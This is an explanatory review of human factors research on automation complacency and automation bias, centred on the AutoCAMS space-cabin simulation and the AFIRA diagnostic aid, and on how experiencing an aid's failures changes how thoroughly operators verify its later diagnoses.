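# How experiencing automation failures changes later checking of automated aids

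## The task of checking an automated aid

An automated aid gives a person an alert, a diagnosis, a recommendation or a finished piece of work, which the person may accept or reject. Examples include car navigation and the diagnostic software used in control rooms. People who have seen an aid fail tend to check its later output more thoroughly than people who have only seen it work, even when both groups have been warned that it can be wrong. This difference can matter when the aid fails again. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that 9 of 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen it fail earlier the same day.

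### A cabin that runs itself

Much of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. It is based on software built for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a closed spacecraft cabin, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology revised that software to study how people respond to advice that is nearly always right.

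Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen (and with it the pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. They usually run without intervention, but faults occasionally occur. The 2012 version has nine possible faults, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. For example, a valve may block, leak or stick open, or a sensor may give false values. The operator has to find the cause and order the right repair.

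When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of AFIRA. The simplest gives only the diagnosis, the next adds a list of actions to take, and the most automated also carries out those actions once the person confirms. All three give the same diagnosis, so the person has the same thing to check in each version.

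The screen also provides the information needed to check the aid. Tank levels, flow rates and a history graph for each subsystem stay hidden until the person clicks on them, and each then appears for 10 seconds. This design suits an experiment because AutoCAMS logs every click, so researchers can see which readings the person opened. An ordinary control panel shows everything at once and leaves no record of which gauges the operator read.

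The person also has two side tasks. Every 60 seconds they have to look up the carbon dioxide value and type it into a field. About twice a minute, at irregular moments, an icon representing the radio link with the spacecraft appears, and they have to click on it as fast as possible. Without these tasks, an operator would have little reason to leave a reading unopened. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete with it for their attention.

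The participants were engineering students who spent a first session of about four hours learning to identify faults by hand and had to pass a test before the main experiment. The experimenters then introduced AFIRA, told them that its reliability was high but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation if a participant later skipped the check. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is a weaker point of the method, because habits that form over months or years in a real control room have only a few hours to form in the laboratory.

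### One fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose something breaks in the nitrogen subsystem. The master alarm turns red, a counter starts timing the fault, and AFIRA displays a diagnosis. Suppose also that this diagnosis implies nitrogen is still flowing at its standard rate.

The person can accept the diagnosis without checking it and send the matching repair order from the maintenance menu. With the most automated version of the aid, they only need to click to confirm. Or they can check the nitrogen flow reading first. If the flow is at its standard rate, the diagnosis has passed one test but needs at least one more. If the flow is far below standard, the diagnosis is wrong, and the person must find the real cause manually.

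A full check takes two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for faults of medium difficulty. The hardest faults require two readings and then two interventions in the system, because the readings alone are not enough to distinguish between two possible causes.

Once the person sends an order, the repair takes 60 seconds. During that time they control the affected subsystem by hand, unless the most automated version of AFIRA does it for them. If the order was correct, the alarm then turns green and the cabin runs automatically again. Otherwise, the alarm stays red and manual control continues until a correct repair is complete.

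People have to do all their checking in the short time between the alarm and the repair order. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, people working with AFIRA took an average of 20.9 to 28.5 seconds, depending on the version, to get from the alarm to the correct order, including any checking. Someone who doesn't open the readings saves part of that time, perhaps just when the next carbon dioxide entry is due. As long as AFIRA is right, the alarm turns green whether or not they checked.

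A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation to skip checks is. Suppose that a full check takes ten seconds, and that the aid gives one wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones, as it did for some of the Berlin participants. Checking all 21 diagnoses takes 210 seconds, while checking none leads to one useless repair that wastes 60 seconds, so skipping the checks saves 150 seconds. This calculation leaves out the state of the cabin, where the air may drift further from its target during the wrong repair. In a real plant or cockpit, such effects would usually matter far more than the time saved.

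### Failures of the aid and errors of the person

Verification, or checking, means looking at information independent of the aid to find out whether the aid's output is right before acting on it. An example is opening the nitrogen flow reading before sending the repair order. Rereading AFIRA's message does not count, because the message comes from the aid itself, and opening the flow reading after sending the order is too late.

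Complacency here means checking less than the situation calls for. It refers only to behaviour, not to the smug state of mind the word describes in everyday speech, so an anxious operator who opens one reading where three are necessary is still complacent. Applying this definition requires a standard for how much checking is enough. For AutoCAMS, the researchers worked out which readings each diagnosis requires and used the share of them that a person opens as a verification score. This standard is fair within the experiment because participants are told to check every diagnosis. In other settings, the right amount of checking is debatable, as the sum above suggests, and a person may have sensible reasons for not verifying everything.

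An automation failure occurs when the aid is wrong, gives no alert when it should, or is unavailable. Two kinds matter most for AutoCAMS, and each can lead to a different error.

In a false diagnosis, AFIRA reports a fault but gives the wrong cause. An operator who sends the repair order for that cause makes a commission error, which means following the aid when it is wrong. Commission errors and complacency often occur together, but neither implies the other. A complacent operator makes no commission error while the aid is right, so complacency can continue for a long time without visible harm. Conversely, some of the Berlin participants opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

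In a miss, a fault develops but AFIRA gives no alarm or diagnosis. Only a person who opens readings when nothing seems wrong will see that a value is drifting. Someone who fails to notice the fault because the aid did not report it makes an omission error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a version of the task in which people had to acknowledge every fault by clicking on an icon, whether or not AFIRA had announced it. They counted an omission error if a value passed the outer boundary of its target range before the person clicked.

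The two errors correspond to AFIRA's two functions. People check the alarm function by looking at the cabin while no alarm is on, and the diagnostic function by comparing AFIRA's diagnosis with the readings. An operator may check one closely and trust the other without checking it. Bahner and colleagues therefore measured the two kinds of checking separately. The distinction matters a good deal when choosing which failures to show in training.

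### Trust is a rating, checking is an act

In this literature, trust means a person's stated belief that the aid will perform well. Manzey and colleagues asked participants, "How much did you trust in the assistance system AFIRA?" Participants answered on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely", before each half-hour block and again at the end. The question appeared among 17 others about trust and reliability, most of which concerned the oxygen supply and the other subsystems, so that participants would not guess which answer the researchers were interested in.

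Researchers measure checking from the log of mouse clicks, without having to ask participants about it. High trust often goes with little checking, but a person may trust AFIRA completely and still open every reading, because the instructions demand it or because two clicks are little trouble. Another may have doubts and send the order anyway, because the radio icon has just appeared. The relationship can also change over time. In the Berlin data, trust recovered after a failure while checking stayed high. Restored trust on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped checking, and a fall in trust does not by itself prove that they have started.

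### A failure has to be noticed

An experienced failure here means one that a person notices while using the aid. Being told that the aid can fail does not count. Neither does a failure that the person misses, since they may learn nothing from it.

When AFIRA gives a false diagnosis in AutoCAMS, operators learn of the error from the task itself within a minute or two. A careful operator notices that the readings contradict the diagnosis, while a careless one sends the wrong repair order, waits 60 seconds and finds the alarm still red, and so has a failed repair to remember.

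Misses give no such signal. If AFIRA and the operator both overlook a fault, no red light shows that something is wrong. Bahner and colleagues wanted trainees to experience misses, so they had to supply the feedback themselves. AFIRA failed to report two of the ten faults in training. The trainees recorded every fault they saw, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. With many aids outside the laboratory, errors also come to light late or never, so the people who work with them may be unaware of most of the failures that have occurred.

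The experimenters in these studies also programmed the failures and chose when they occurred. They usually scheduled them after a run of correct diagnoses, because the first failure a person encounters with a given aid tests the habits they formed while it was working.

### Where the question came from

The worry about complacency is older than AutoCAMS. The standard example is a pilot who relies on the autopilot so much that he stops monitoring it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh brought the problem into the laboratory in 1993. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described a related problem, in which people may use an aid's advice as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They named this automation bias, and the distinction between omission and commission errors comes from the same line of work.

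Lee and Moray reported in 1992 that a single failure could considerably lower operators' trust in a system, and later studies found the same. If people stop checking because they trust a system too much, a failure could plausibly make them start again, but this assumes that their behaviour changes with their trust ratings.

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper tested the assumption in 2006. They gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice, told others only that failures might occur, and recorded what each group looked at before accepting AFIRA's advice. The trainees who had experienced failures checked more. This was a more direct test than a trust questionnaire, and the later Berlin experiments used the same approach.

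In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) described two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust a little and makes checking seem less necessary. The person checks less, and when nothing bad happens, the saved effort encourages them to check even less. A failure drives a second loop in the opposite direction, which the researchers expected to be much stronger. They designed their experiment to find out how trust, checking and the risk of a commission error change as correct diagnoses accumulate, and whether those changes depend on having experienced a failure before.

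## Measuring whether people check more after a failure

The Berlin group computed several measures of checking from the AutoCAMS click log, and researchers using other simulators have tracked people's eye movements. Experimenters can also plant a failure and see who catches it. These measures sometimes disagree, so whether a study finds an effect can depend on which one it uses.

### The share of necessary readings

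Manzey and colleagues calculated the verification score separately for each fault:

verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings on the list

A reading counts only if the person opens it after the alarm and before the first repair order. If a check also requires interventions in the system, each correct intervention counts as an additional item.

Suppose that a diagnosis needs four readings and the user opens three of them, for a score of 0.75. The next fault needs two readings, and the user opens both and scores 1. The third fault, one of the hardest, needs two readings and two interventions. The user opens both readings but skips both interventions, and scores 0.5. The user's average over the three faults is 0.75. The researcher calculates this average for every user and then compares the group averages. If people who had seen the aid fail averaged 0.90 and the others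 averaged 0.75, the failure would have raised checking by 15 percentage points.

Opening three of four readings gives a score of 0.75 but may give no protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the fourth reading may be the only one that contradicts it. The average also hides how a person's checking varies from fault to fault. Someone who opens three of four readings on every fault gets the same score as someone who opens all four on three faults and none on a fourth.

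The result also depends on the list, as Manzey and colleagues' first experiment shows. It had 56 students in four groups of 14. Three groups each used a different version of AFIRA, and the fourth found every fault by hand. Everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each, but the AFIRA groups had the aid only in the second, third and fourth blocks. All its diagnoses were correct until an extra, seventh fault in the fourth block, which it diagnosed wrongly.

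Manzey and colleagues scored this experiment twice, once with the list of necessary readings and once with a longer list of all the readings that could help. Scores on the longer list fell from block to block, which looks like growing complacency, but scores on the shorter list stayed level at an average of 93.5%. The level scores suggest that people had learned which readings they could safely skip, which is how Manzey and colleagues interpreted them. Two studies that use different lists may therefore get different results on whether people are checking less, even if their participants behave the same way.

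### The time before the repair order

Verification time is easier to record:

verification time = time of the first repair order − time of the alarm

Timing stops at the first order, right or wrong. Researchers don't need a list of necessary readings, so they could use this measure with almost any aid. But the interval includes everything the person does between the alarm and the order, such as reading AFIRA's message, clicking on the radio icon or searching the maintenance menu.

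In the first experiment, people with the most automated version of AFIRA took significantly less time than people with the simplest version, although the two groups opened a similar share of the necessary readings overall. The faster group may have saved time partly by checking less, because they tended to skip the interventions on the hardest faults. But they also needed only one click to confirm a repair, while the others had to pick the order from a menu, which counted toward their time.

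Small effects can also fail to show up in verification time. In the second experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues found no difference in time between people who had seen an early failure and people who had not, although the first group had opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the second 92.0%. The extra readings may have taken too little time to detect. With about three necessary readings per fault, a gap of 5.4 percentage points amounts to about one extra reading every six faults. Even if each reading takes five seconds, that adds less than a second per fault to an interval of 20 seconds or more.

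### Watching while the aid is silent

Neither of these measures works for the alarm function. When AFIRA is silent there is no diagnosis to test and no alarm to start the clock. Bahner and colleagues therefore counted information requests, meaning clicks that open a reading, during the last 120 seconds before each fault:

requests per minute = requests in the last 120 seconds ÷ 2

The participants did not know a fault was coming, so these two minutes sample how they normally watched the cabin. The request rate can show that one group looks more often than another, but not whether either looks often enough or in the right places. Each reading disappears after 10 seconds, so a person who keeps a single tank level in view for a minute makes six requests. Someone who opens six different readings in that minute makes the same number but learns far more about the cabin. Participants may also have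 made some requests for the side task of recording a value every minute.

To judge whether a checking rate is high enough, researchers need a model of how often a person should look. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. They found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to older data, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best strategy, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made their monitoring worse, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor monitoring.

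When people can check a display without clicking, researchers can track their eye movements instead of counting clicks. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises three studies that did this. People who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. In two other studies, researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, and complacency persisted. Eye tracking records where people look, but they may not take in what is there. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and were still wrong about which mode it was in.

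A questionnaire is cheaper than an eye tracker but measures behaviour less directly. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people an online questionnaire about their attitudes to monitoring. The participants also estimated how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations. People whose answers favoured monitoring gave higher estimates, and the correlation with predicted neglect was −0.42. Both measures are self-reports, and Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that observed monitoring would be stronger evidence.

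### Errors at a planted failure

When experimenters plant a failure, they count the people who fall for it:

commission error rate = people who followed the false diagnosis ÷ people who received it

The omission error rate is calculated the same way for a miss, with the number of people who failed to notice the fault as the numerator. These rates measure what an operator's employer would care about most, but they need a baseline because some faults are hard to diagnose with or without an aid. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 of the 42 people working with AFIRA followed the false diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people working without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore not especially difficult, and most of the errors must have involved the aid.

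Some researchers have used such errors as the measure of complacency. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain.

Another drawback of a planted failure is that it changes the people it tests, so experimenters can measure each person's response to a first failure only once. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the groups with and without earlier experience of misses differed sharply at the first planted miss but not at the second, probably because the inexperienced group had by then learned the same lesson from the first.

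### Little room for improvement

The verification score cannot exceed 100%, and most people in the first experiment were already close to that although they had never seen AFIRA fail. On average, they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, so a failure could have raised the score by at most 6.5 percentage points. The average was 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest.

This ceiling can make a strong effect look weak. The two groups' scores in the second experiment, 92.0% and 97.4%, differ by only 5.4 percentage points, but the share of necessary readings left unopened was about two-thirds lower in the higher-scoring group (2.6% versus 8.0%). The ceiling can also hide an effect altogether. If both groups in a study score 98%, we learn little about whether a failure would change the behaviour of people who normally check half as much.

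Bahner and colleagues did not have this problem, since their participants opened only about 60% of the listed readings. Part of the difference may come from the list, which covered all the readings "relevant" to a diagnosis and may have included some that were useful but not necessary. With more room to vary, the score also predicted errors. People who caught the false diagnosis at the end had averaged 0.89 on earlier faults, compared with 0.49 for those who followed it. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the scores of people who caught the false diagnosis and those who followed it did not differ significantly.

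### Opening a reading without taking it in

Of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis in that experiment, only 7 had left out part of the check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to refute the diagnosis but still sent the wrong repair order. They may have seen the contradiction and decided to believe AFIRA, or opened the readings without taking them in. Both cases receive a full verification score, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

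Manzey and colleagues examined the time per reading, which is the average time a person spends on each reading they open. While AFIRA was right, people who would later catch its error and people who would later miss it spent about the same time per reading. When AFIRA gave the false diagnosis, those who caught it slowed down, while those who followed it kept their usual pace. An attentive reader should pause at a number that contradicts the diagnosis, so the unchanged pace suggests that these people did not take in what they read. Manzey and colleagues called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They thought it unlikely that participants had misunderstood the readings, since the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted AFIRA.

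Time per reading is indirect evidence, though. People may slow down because they have already noticed something odd, so a longer time does not show that they were more attentive beforehand. Someone who saw the contradiction and quickly dismissed it would keep to the usual pace, as would someone who missed it.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues added recall questions. The simulation stopped as soon as a person had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, which was false. The person then had to report what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. The researchers compared these answers with the click log to sort the errors by cause. People who followed the false diagnosis had either not finished checking it, finished checking but been unable to report the result, or known about the contradiction and followed the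 diagnosis anyway.

Eleven of the 88 participants followed the false diagnosis. Six of them had not finished the check. Of the five who had, four could not report correctly what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard rate when it was far lower, and the fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA but could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis. Among the 77 who caught the error, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

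This is better evidence than the timing, but it is not conclusive, partly because the group is only four people. People who have just discovered a contradiction also have good reason to remember it, so their better recall is partly a result of catching the error. The three who reported a standard flow gave the value that AFIRA's diagnosis implied. They may have misread the gauge, or they may have forgotten the number and reconstructed it from the diagnosis when asked.

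Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a false diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to check it. A rise in the verification score after a failure therefore shows that people open more readings, but a second measure is needed to show that they also pay attention to them.

### Making the comparison fair

Even a good measure of checking can mislead if the groups being compared differ in other ways. Outside the laboratory, people who check more also notice more failures. A survey could therefore find that operators who remember failures check more, even if no failure had changed anyone's behaviour. Randomly assigning who experiences the early failure solves this problem.

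Both groups also need the same warning. If only one group received it, researchers couldn't tell whether a later difference between the groups came from the failure or the warning. In the second experiment, both groups received the same warning and the same practice with correct diagnoses.

Manzey and colleagues based the verification score only on faults that AFIRA had diagnosed correctly. When a diagnosis is wrong, a reading that does not fit may prompt a careful person to look further. Including those trials would mix this immediate reaction with the lasting habit that the researchers wanted to measure. In the first experiment, they also matched the type and difficulty of the faults across blocks, so harder faults could not explain a change over time.

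Participants should not know when the session will end, because they may expect a trick in the last few minutes and become more careful. In the second experiment, all 88 people were told that there would be five half-hour blocks, but half of them stopped after one block and the rest after four.

Finally, the study needs enough people, especially if it measures commission errors. The difference in these errors in the second experiment (9 against 2) was statistically significant, but it would not have been if two of the nine people had caught the mistake. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 75 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 20% to 5%. A study that uses the verification score can include fewer people, because each person who works through 20 correct diagnoses provides 20 scores instead of a single yes or no. In the second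 experiment, the difference in scores was significant with only the 44 people who worked through the long session.

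## How people check an aid that has never failed them

The effect of a failure depends on how much people were checking before it happened. In laboratory studies, many people overlook the first failure of an aid that has worked well, even after being warned that it can fail. Most researchers recorded only whether people caught the failure, so it is harder to establish whether people check less and less as correct outputs accumulate.

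### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation. People steered a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to give an early account of the first experiment, which had 24 adults and twelve ten-minute blocks.

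In each block, the pointers on four gauges drifted off centre a total of 16 times. Normally the automation turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key before the gauge reset itself. For some people the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for others it caught 9. For the rest it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

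Both groups had detected most malfunctions when they did all three tasks by hand. Once the automation took over the gauges, people whose automation alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while people whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. The difference was significant in every block except the first. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues reported that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. They also found that it disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, because people then caught failures very efficiently at any level of reliability.

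Discussions of complacency usually start with this experiment, but its participants worked with automation that failed many times. In the first ten blocks, it failed 20 times for participants whose automation had constant high reliability, 70 times for those whose automation had constant low reliability and 45 times for those whose automation alternated between the two. The number of failures therefore cannot explain why the alternating group did best. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that when automation behaves consistently, people form an opinion of it early and then stop revising that opinion.

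The feedback may also have helped keep detection low. The pointer jumped back to the centre at once when someone caught a failure, but if they missed it, the gauge reset after ten seconds with no indication that anything had gone wrong. A person who missed most failures could reasonably have believed that the automation was working well.

People caught failures at similar rates whether the automation's reliability was constantly high or constantly low, which surprised the researchers. But the study had only 24 people across four schedules, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Merritt and colleagues cite another study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working by hand.

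For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but never did as well as the alternating group. Some of that improvement may have come simply from having more malfunctions to detect.

### One failure after faultless service

Cockpit automation that failed often would not stay in use, so Molloy and Parasuraman used a single failure in their 1996 experiment. They found that people were less likely to notice the failure when it came late in a session than when it came early. This is consistent with growing complacency, but people also get worse at watching for rare events as they tire, even without an aid.

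Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how people monitor systems with reliability closer to that of real equipment. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One test was whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored less well when the system was more reliable, when they had more experience with it and when the displays were harder to monitor.

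People's trust rose with reliability. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which appears to cover the same two studies, also found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored worse overall. Trust may have made them careless, but poor monitoring may also have increased their trust.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed an error and rose among those who did not. High trust can therefore be a result of overlooking failures as well as a cause.

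About two-thirds of these people did not experience the miss as a failure, so an employer who looks only at the aid's error log would overestimate how many of its users have experienced one.

The difference between the two errors makes sense, since only a false alarm puts something on the screen to examine. But each person could encounter both errors in the same session, so catching one may have made them more alert to the other.

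In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants viewed simulated heart rate tracings with alerts from a system that had low reliability, had high reliability or made only one error. Nobody in the single-error group rejected the incorrect alert, even though the error was visible. Some may not have been able to tell it was wrong, because reading a tracing takes skill. Interpreting this result requires a comparison with people who read the same tracing without alerts.

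### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control task. A control group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that was right for several trials, which made their diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, one group received wrong advice and another received no advice.

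Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attributed the slower responses and smaller loss of accuracy after missing advice to complacency. Earlier comparisons of the two errors had been hard to interpret because people expected one more than the other. In this study, both were unexpected and followed the same run of correct advice.

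By contrast, Foroughi and colleagues' participants had more trouble with the miss, probably because a lack of output meant something different in their experiment. Someone waiting for a diagnosis can see that it is missing and start working on the problem, but someone watching a search feed doesn't know that there is anything to find. Missing output is probably less harmful when people already know that they have a problem to solve.

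Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than having no aid. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. Correct advice improved their decisions considerably, but pilots given incorrect advice did worse than those without an aid, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. How often people make this error varies a great deal, even within one laboratory. In two earlier Berlin studies with a diagnostic aid, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

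The work the aid takes over may explain some of this variation. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a NASA talk by Wickens (2021), described an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. One version of the aid drew a guidance line, and another also steered the arm along it. Participants had several hours of practice and six trials with perfect automation. On the seventh trial, the aid had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning about nearby hazards also failed.

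People with the automatic steering had performed best while the coordinates were right, but performed worst when the coordinates were wrong. Wickens reports that people look less at a process when automation does more of the work. By contrast, Manzey and colleagues found that people using AutoCAMS followed the wrong diagnosis about as often whether or not the aid also carried out the repair. The results may differ because the robotic arm's automatic steering left people with little to do while the arm was moving, whereas every version of AFIRA required them to accept or reject a diagnosis.

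People may also fail to check because the information they need is hard to get. In another experiment that Wickens described, 48 people with air-traffic experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had only the usual radar picture, which shows relative heights poorly. The other half also had a side view showing altitude. The first failure harmed performance much less in the group with the side view. Errors in the other group may therefore have had more to do with the display than with people's willingness to check.

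### Expecting a failure without having met one

People who have never seen an aid fail can still have expectations about when it is likely to fail. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) tested whether such expectations affect how people detect a failure in simulated air-traffic control. The automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft, but missed one. The researchers told some people that its reliability would be constant and others that it would vary. The failure came when people expected either high or low reliability.

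People were better at catching the failure when they expected low reliability. Expectations can therefore affect detection even when people have no failures to remember, which matters for the use of warnings in training. But people's trust rose as they spent more time on the task before the failure, so the instructions did not permanently set their opinion of the automation.

People can also learn where to look from using an aid. In a 2025 air-traffic experiment with 192 people, one aid highlighted aircraft in conflict or close to it, which gave people a way to check a second aid that resolved conflicts on its own. When only the second aid failed, people who had both aids caught the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the second aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower.

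When the highlighting itself failed, the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher among people who had only the highlighting than among people who had only the resolving aid. It was 15 points higher among people who had both aids when both failed. They had apparently stopped searching the rest of the screen. Using one aid to check another works only if the two do not fail together, and people who have never seen either fail have little reason to worry that they will.

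### What a missed failure says about checking

Most of these experiments measured whether people caught a failure and inferred how much they had checked.

| Study | Aid's record before the critical failure | What the researchers recorded | Evidence about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) | Repeated failures | Failures detected | Inferred |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Highly reliable in some conditions | Failures detected | Inferred |
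| Wickens and colleagues (2015) | Several correct trials | Accuracy and speed of diagnosis, workload | Inferred |
| Bowden and colleagues | No failures | Detection of one miss, trust, workload | Inferred |
| Foroughi and colleagues | No failures | Detection of two errors, trust, eye movements | Measured as looking |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 correct diagnoses | Readings opened, wrong diagnoses followed | Measured directly |

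The inference is reasonable in some tasks. In the 1993 flight simulation, a drifting pointer stayed visible for ten seconds. Suppose that a person looks at the gauges at regular intervals longer than that, and recognises every drift they see. Then:

share of failures caught = 10 ÷ seconds between looks

Someone who looks every 12.5 seconds catches 80% of the failures, and someone who looks every 30 seconds catches a third. A low detection rate could therefore come from a person who still checks the gauges twice a minute. If people had at least 30 seconds to detect each failure, the same person would catch them all, and the experimenter would see no complacency.

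In other tasks, it can be wrong to infer that people who followed a false diagnosis hadn't checked it. Most of the people who followed the false diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had completed the check, but a researcher without the log of their clicks would probably have concluded that they had skipped it.

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring checking. Foroughi and colleagues found that people who caught the errors looked longer at the central sensor feed and returned to it more often. People who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern over the two minutes centred on the failure. But half of that period came after the error had begun, when someone who had noticed a problem would naturally look around more, so catching the error may partly explain the more complex pattern.

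### Neglect and efficient pruning

Even a direct measure of checking can make skill look like complacency. As people get to know a system, they learn which readings they need and stop opening the others. This saves effort without making a wrong diagnosis harder to catch. Skipping a reading is neglect only if that reading could have exposed an error.

Suppose six readings are relevant to a diagnosis, but three of them are enough to test it. A beginner opens all six. After some practice, they open only the three they need. Their score on the full list falls from 100% to 50%, but their verification score, which counts only necessary readings, stays at 100%. If they later drop one of those three, the full-list score falls to 33% and the verification score to 67%, and they could now miss an error that the dropped reading would have revealed.

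In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, scores from the click logs fell on the long list but stayed level on the short one, which suggests that participants dropped some checks but kept those on the short list. They may have been more conscientious than most users, though, because they had recently been trained and warned to check.

Dropping redundant checks cannot explain the missed failures in the flight simulation, because each of the four gauges could drift independently. People could save effort only by looking at the gauges less often. This looks more like neglect than a good use of limited attention, because their other work did not benefit. Steering did not differ significantly between people whose automation had constant reliability and those whose automation alternated, although the constant group caught far fewer failures. Bowden and colleagues likewise found that automation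 lowered people's workload without improving their performance on the tasks they still did by hand. Participants also felt less engaged.

### Whether checking keeps falling

Detection in the constant group seems to have dropped soon after the automation took over, whereas the popular account is that people check a little less after every correct output. The group had caught most malfunctions when working by hand, but according to the 1992 report, its detection stayed low under automation while detection in the alternating group rose. That rise would explain why the gap between the groups widened over time in the 1993 experiment, which is often taken to support the popular account. The improvement over time in Bagheri and Jamieson's reanalysis also counts against a steady decline.

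Bailey and Scerbo's results are better evidence for a continuing decline, because monitoring worsened as people gained experience with the system. Bailey reported this for highly reliable systems. If the decline continued across separate sessions, tiredness within a session can't fully explain it. But these were detection results, so we can't tell from them whether people looked less often or looked just as often and took in less.

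When researchers logged the checks directly, necessary checking stayed level through 18 correct diagnoses, but that is a short run and the participants started from an unusually high level. Together, these studies suggest that monitoring drops early when people have other work to do, and they make a further decline plausible for very reliable systems. They do not show that monitoring falls steadily with each correct output. Reichenbach and colleagues tested that idea more directly by varying how many correct diagnoses people received before a wrong one.

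## What one failure changes during the hours that follow

Reichenbach and colleagues gave 88 engineering students a series of correct diagnoses and then a false one. They varied the length of the series and whether the session had also begun with a false diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues later reported this as the second of their two experiments.

### A false diagnosis at the start

The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Everyone used the most automated version of AFIRA. Two groups worked for a single half-hour block, in which AFIRA gave five correct diagnoses in a row. The other two worked for four blocks and received 20 correct diagnoses. One of the one-block groups and one of the four-block groups also received a false diagnosis at the first fault. Every session ended with a false diagnosis.

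The final false diagnosis was the second failure for the half of the students in the early-failure groups and the first for the half in the comparison groups. To see how checking and trust changed over time, the researchers used only the 44 students in the two-hour sessions.

The early-failure group opened 97.4% of the necessary readings in those sessions, and the comparison group opened 92.0%. Over 20 correct diagnoses, people in the comparison group therefore skipped on average about five of roughly 60 readings, and people in the early-failure group skipped one or two.

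These averages don't show who skipped the readings. The comparison group would average 92% if everyone skipped about one reading in twelve, or if 18 people opened everything and four opened little more than half. In the second case, an early failure would help a few careless people and make no difference to the rest. A trainer would want to know whether everyone needs to experience a failure or only the few who skip checks.

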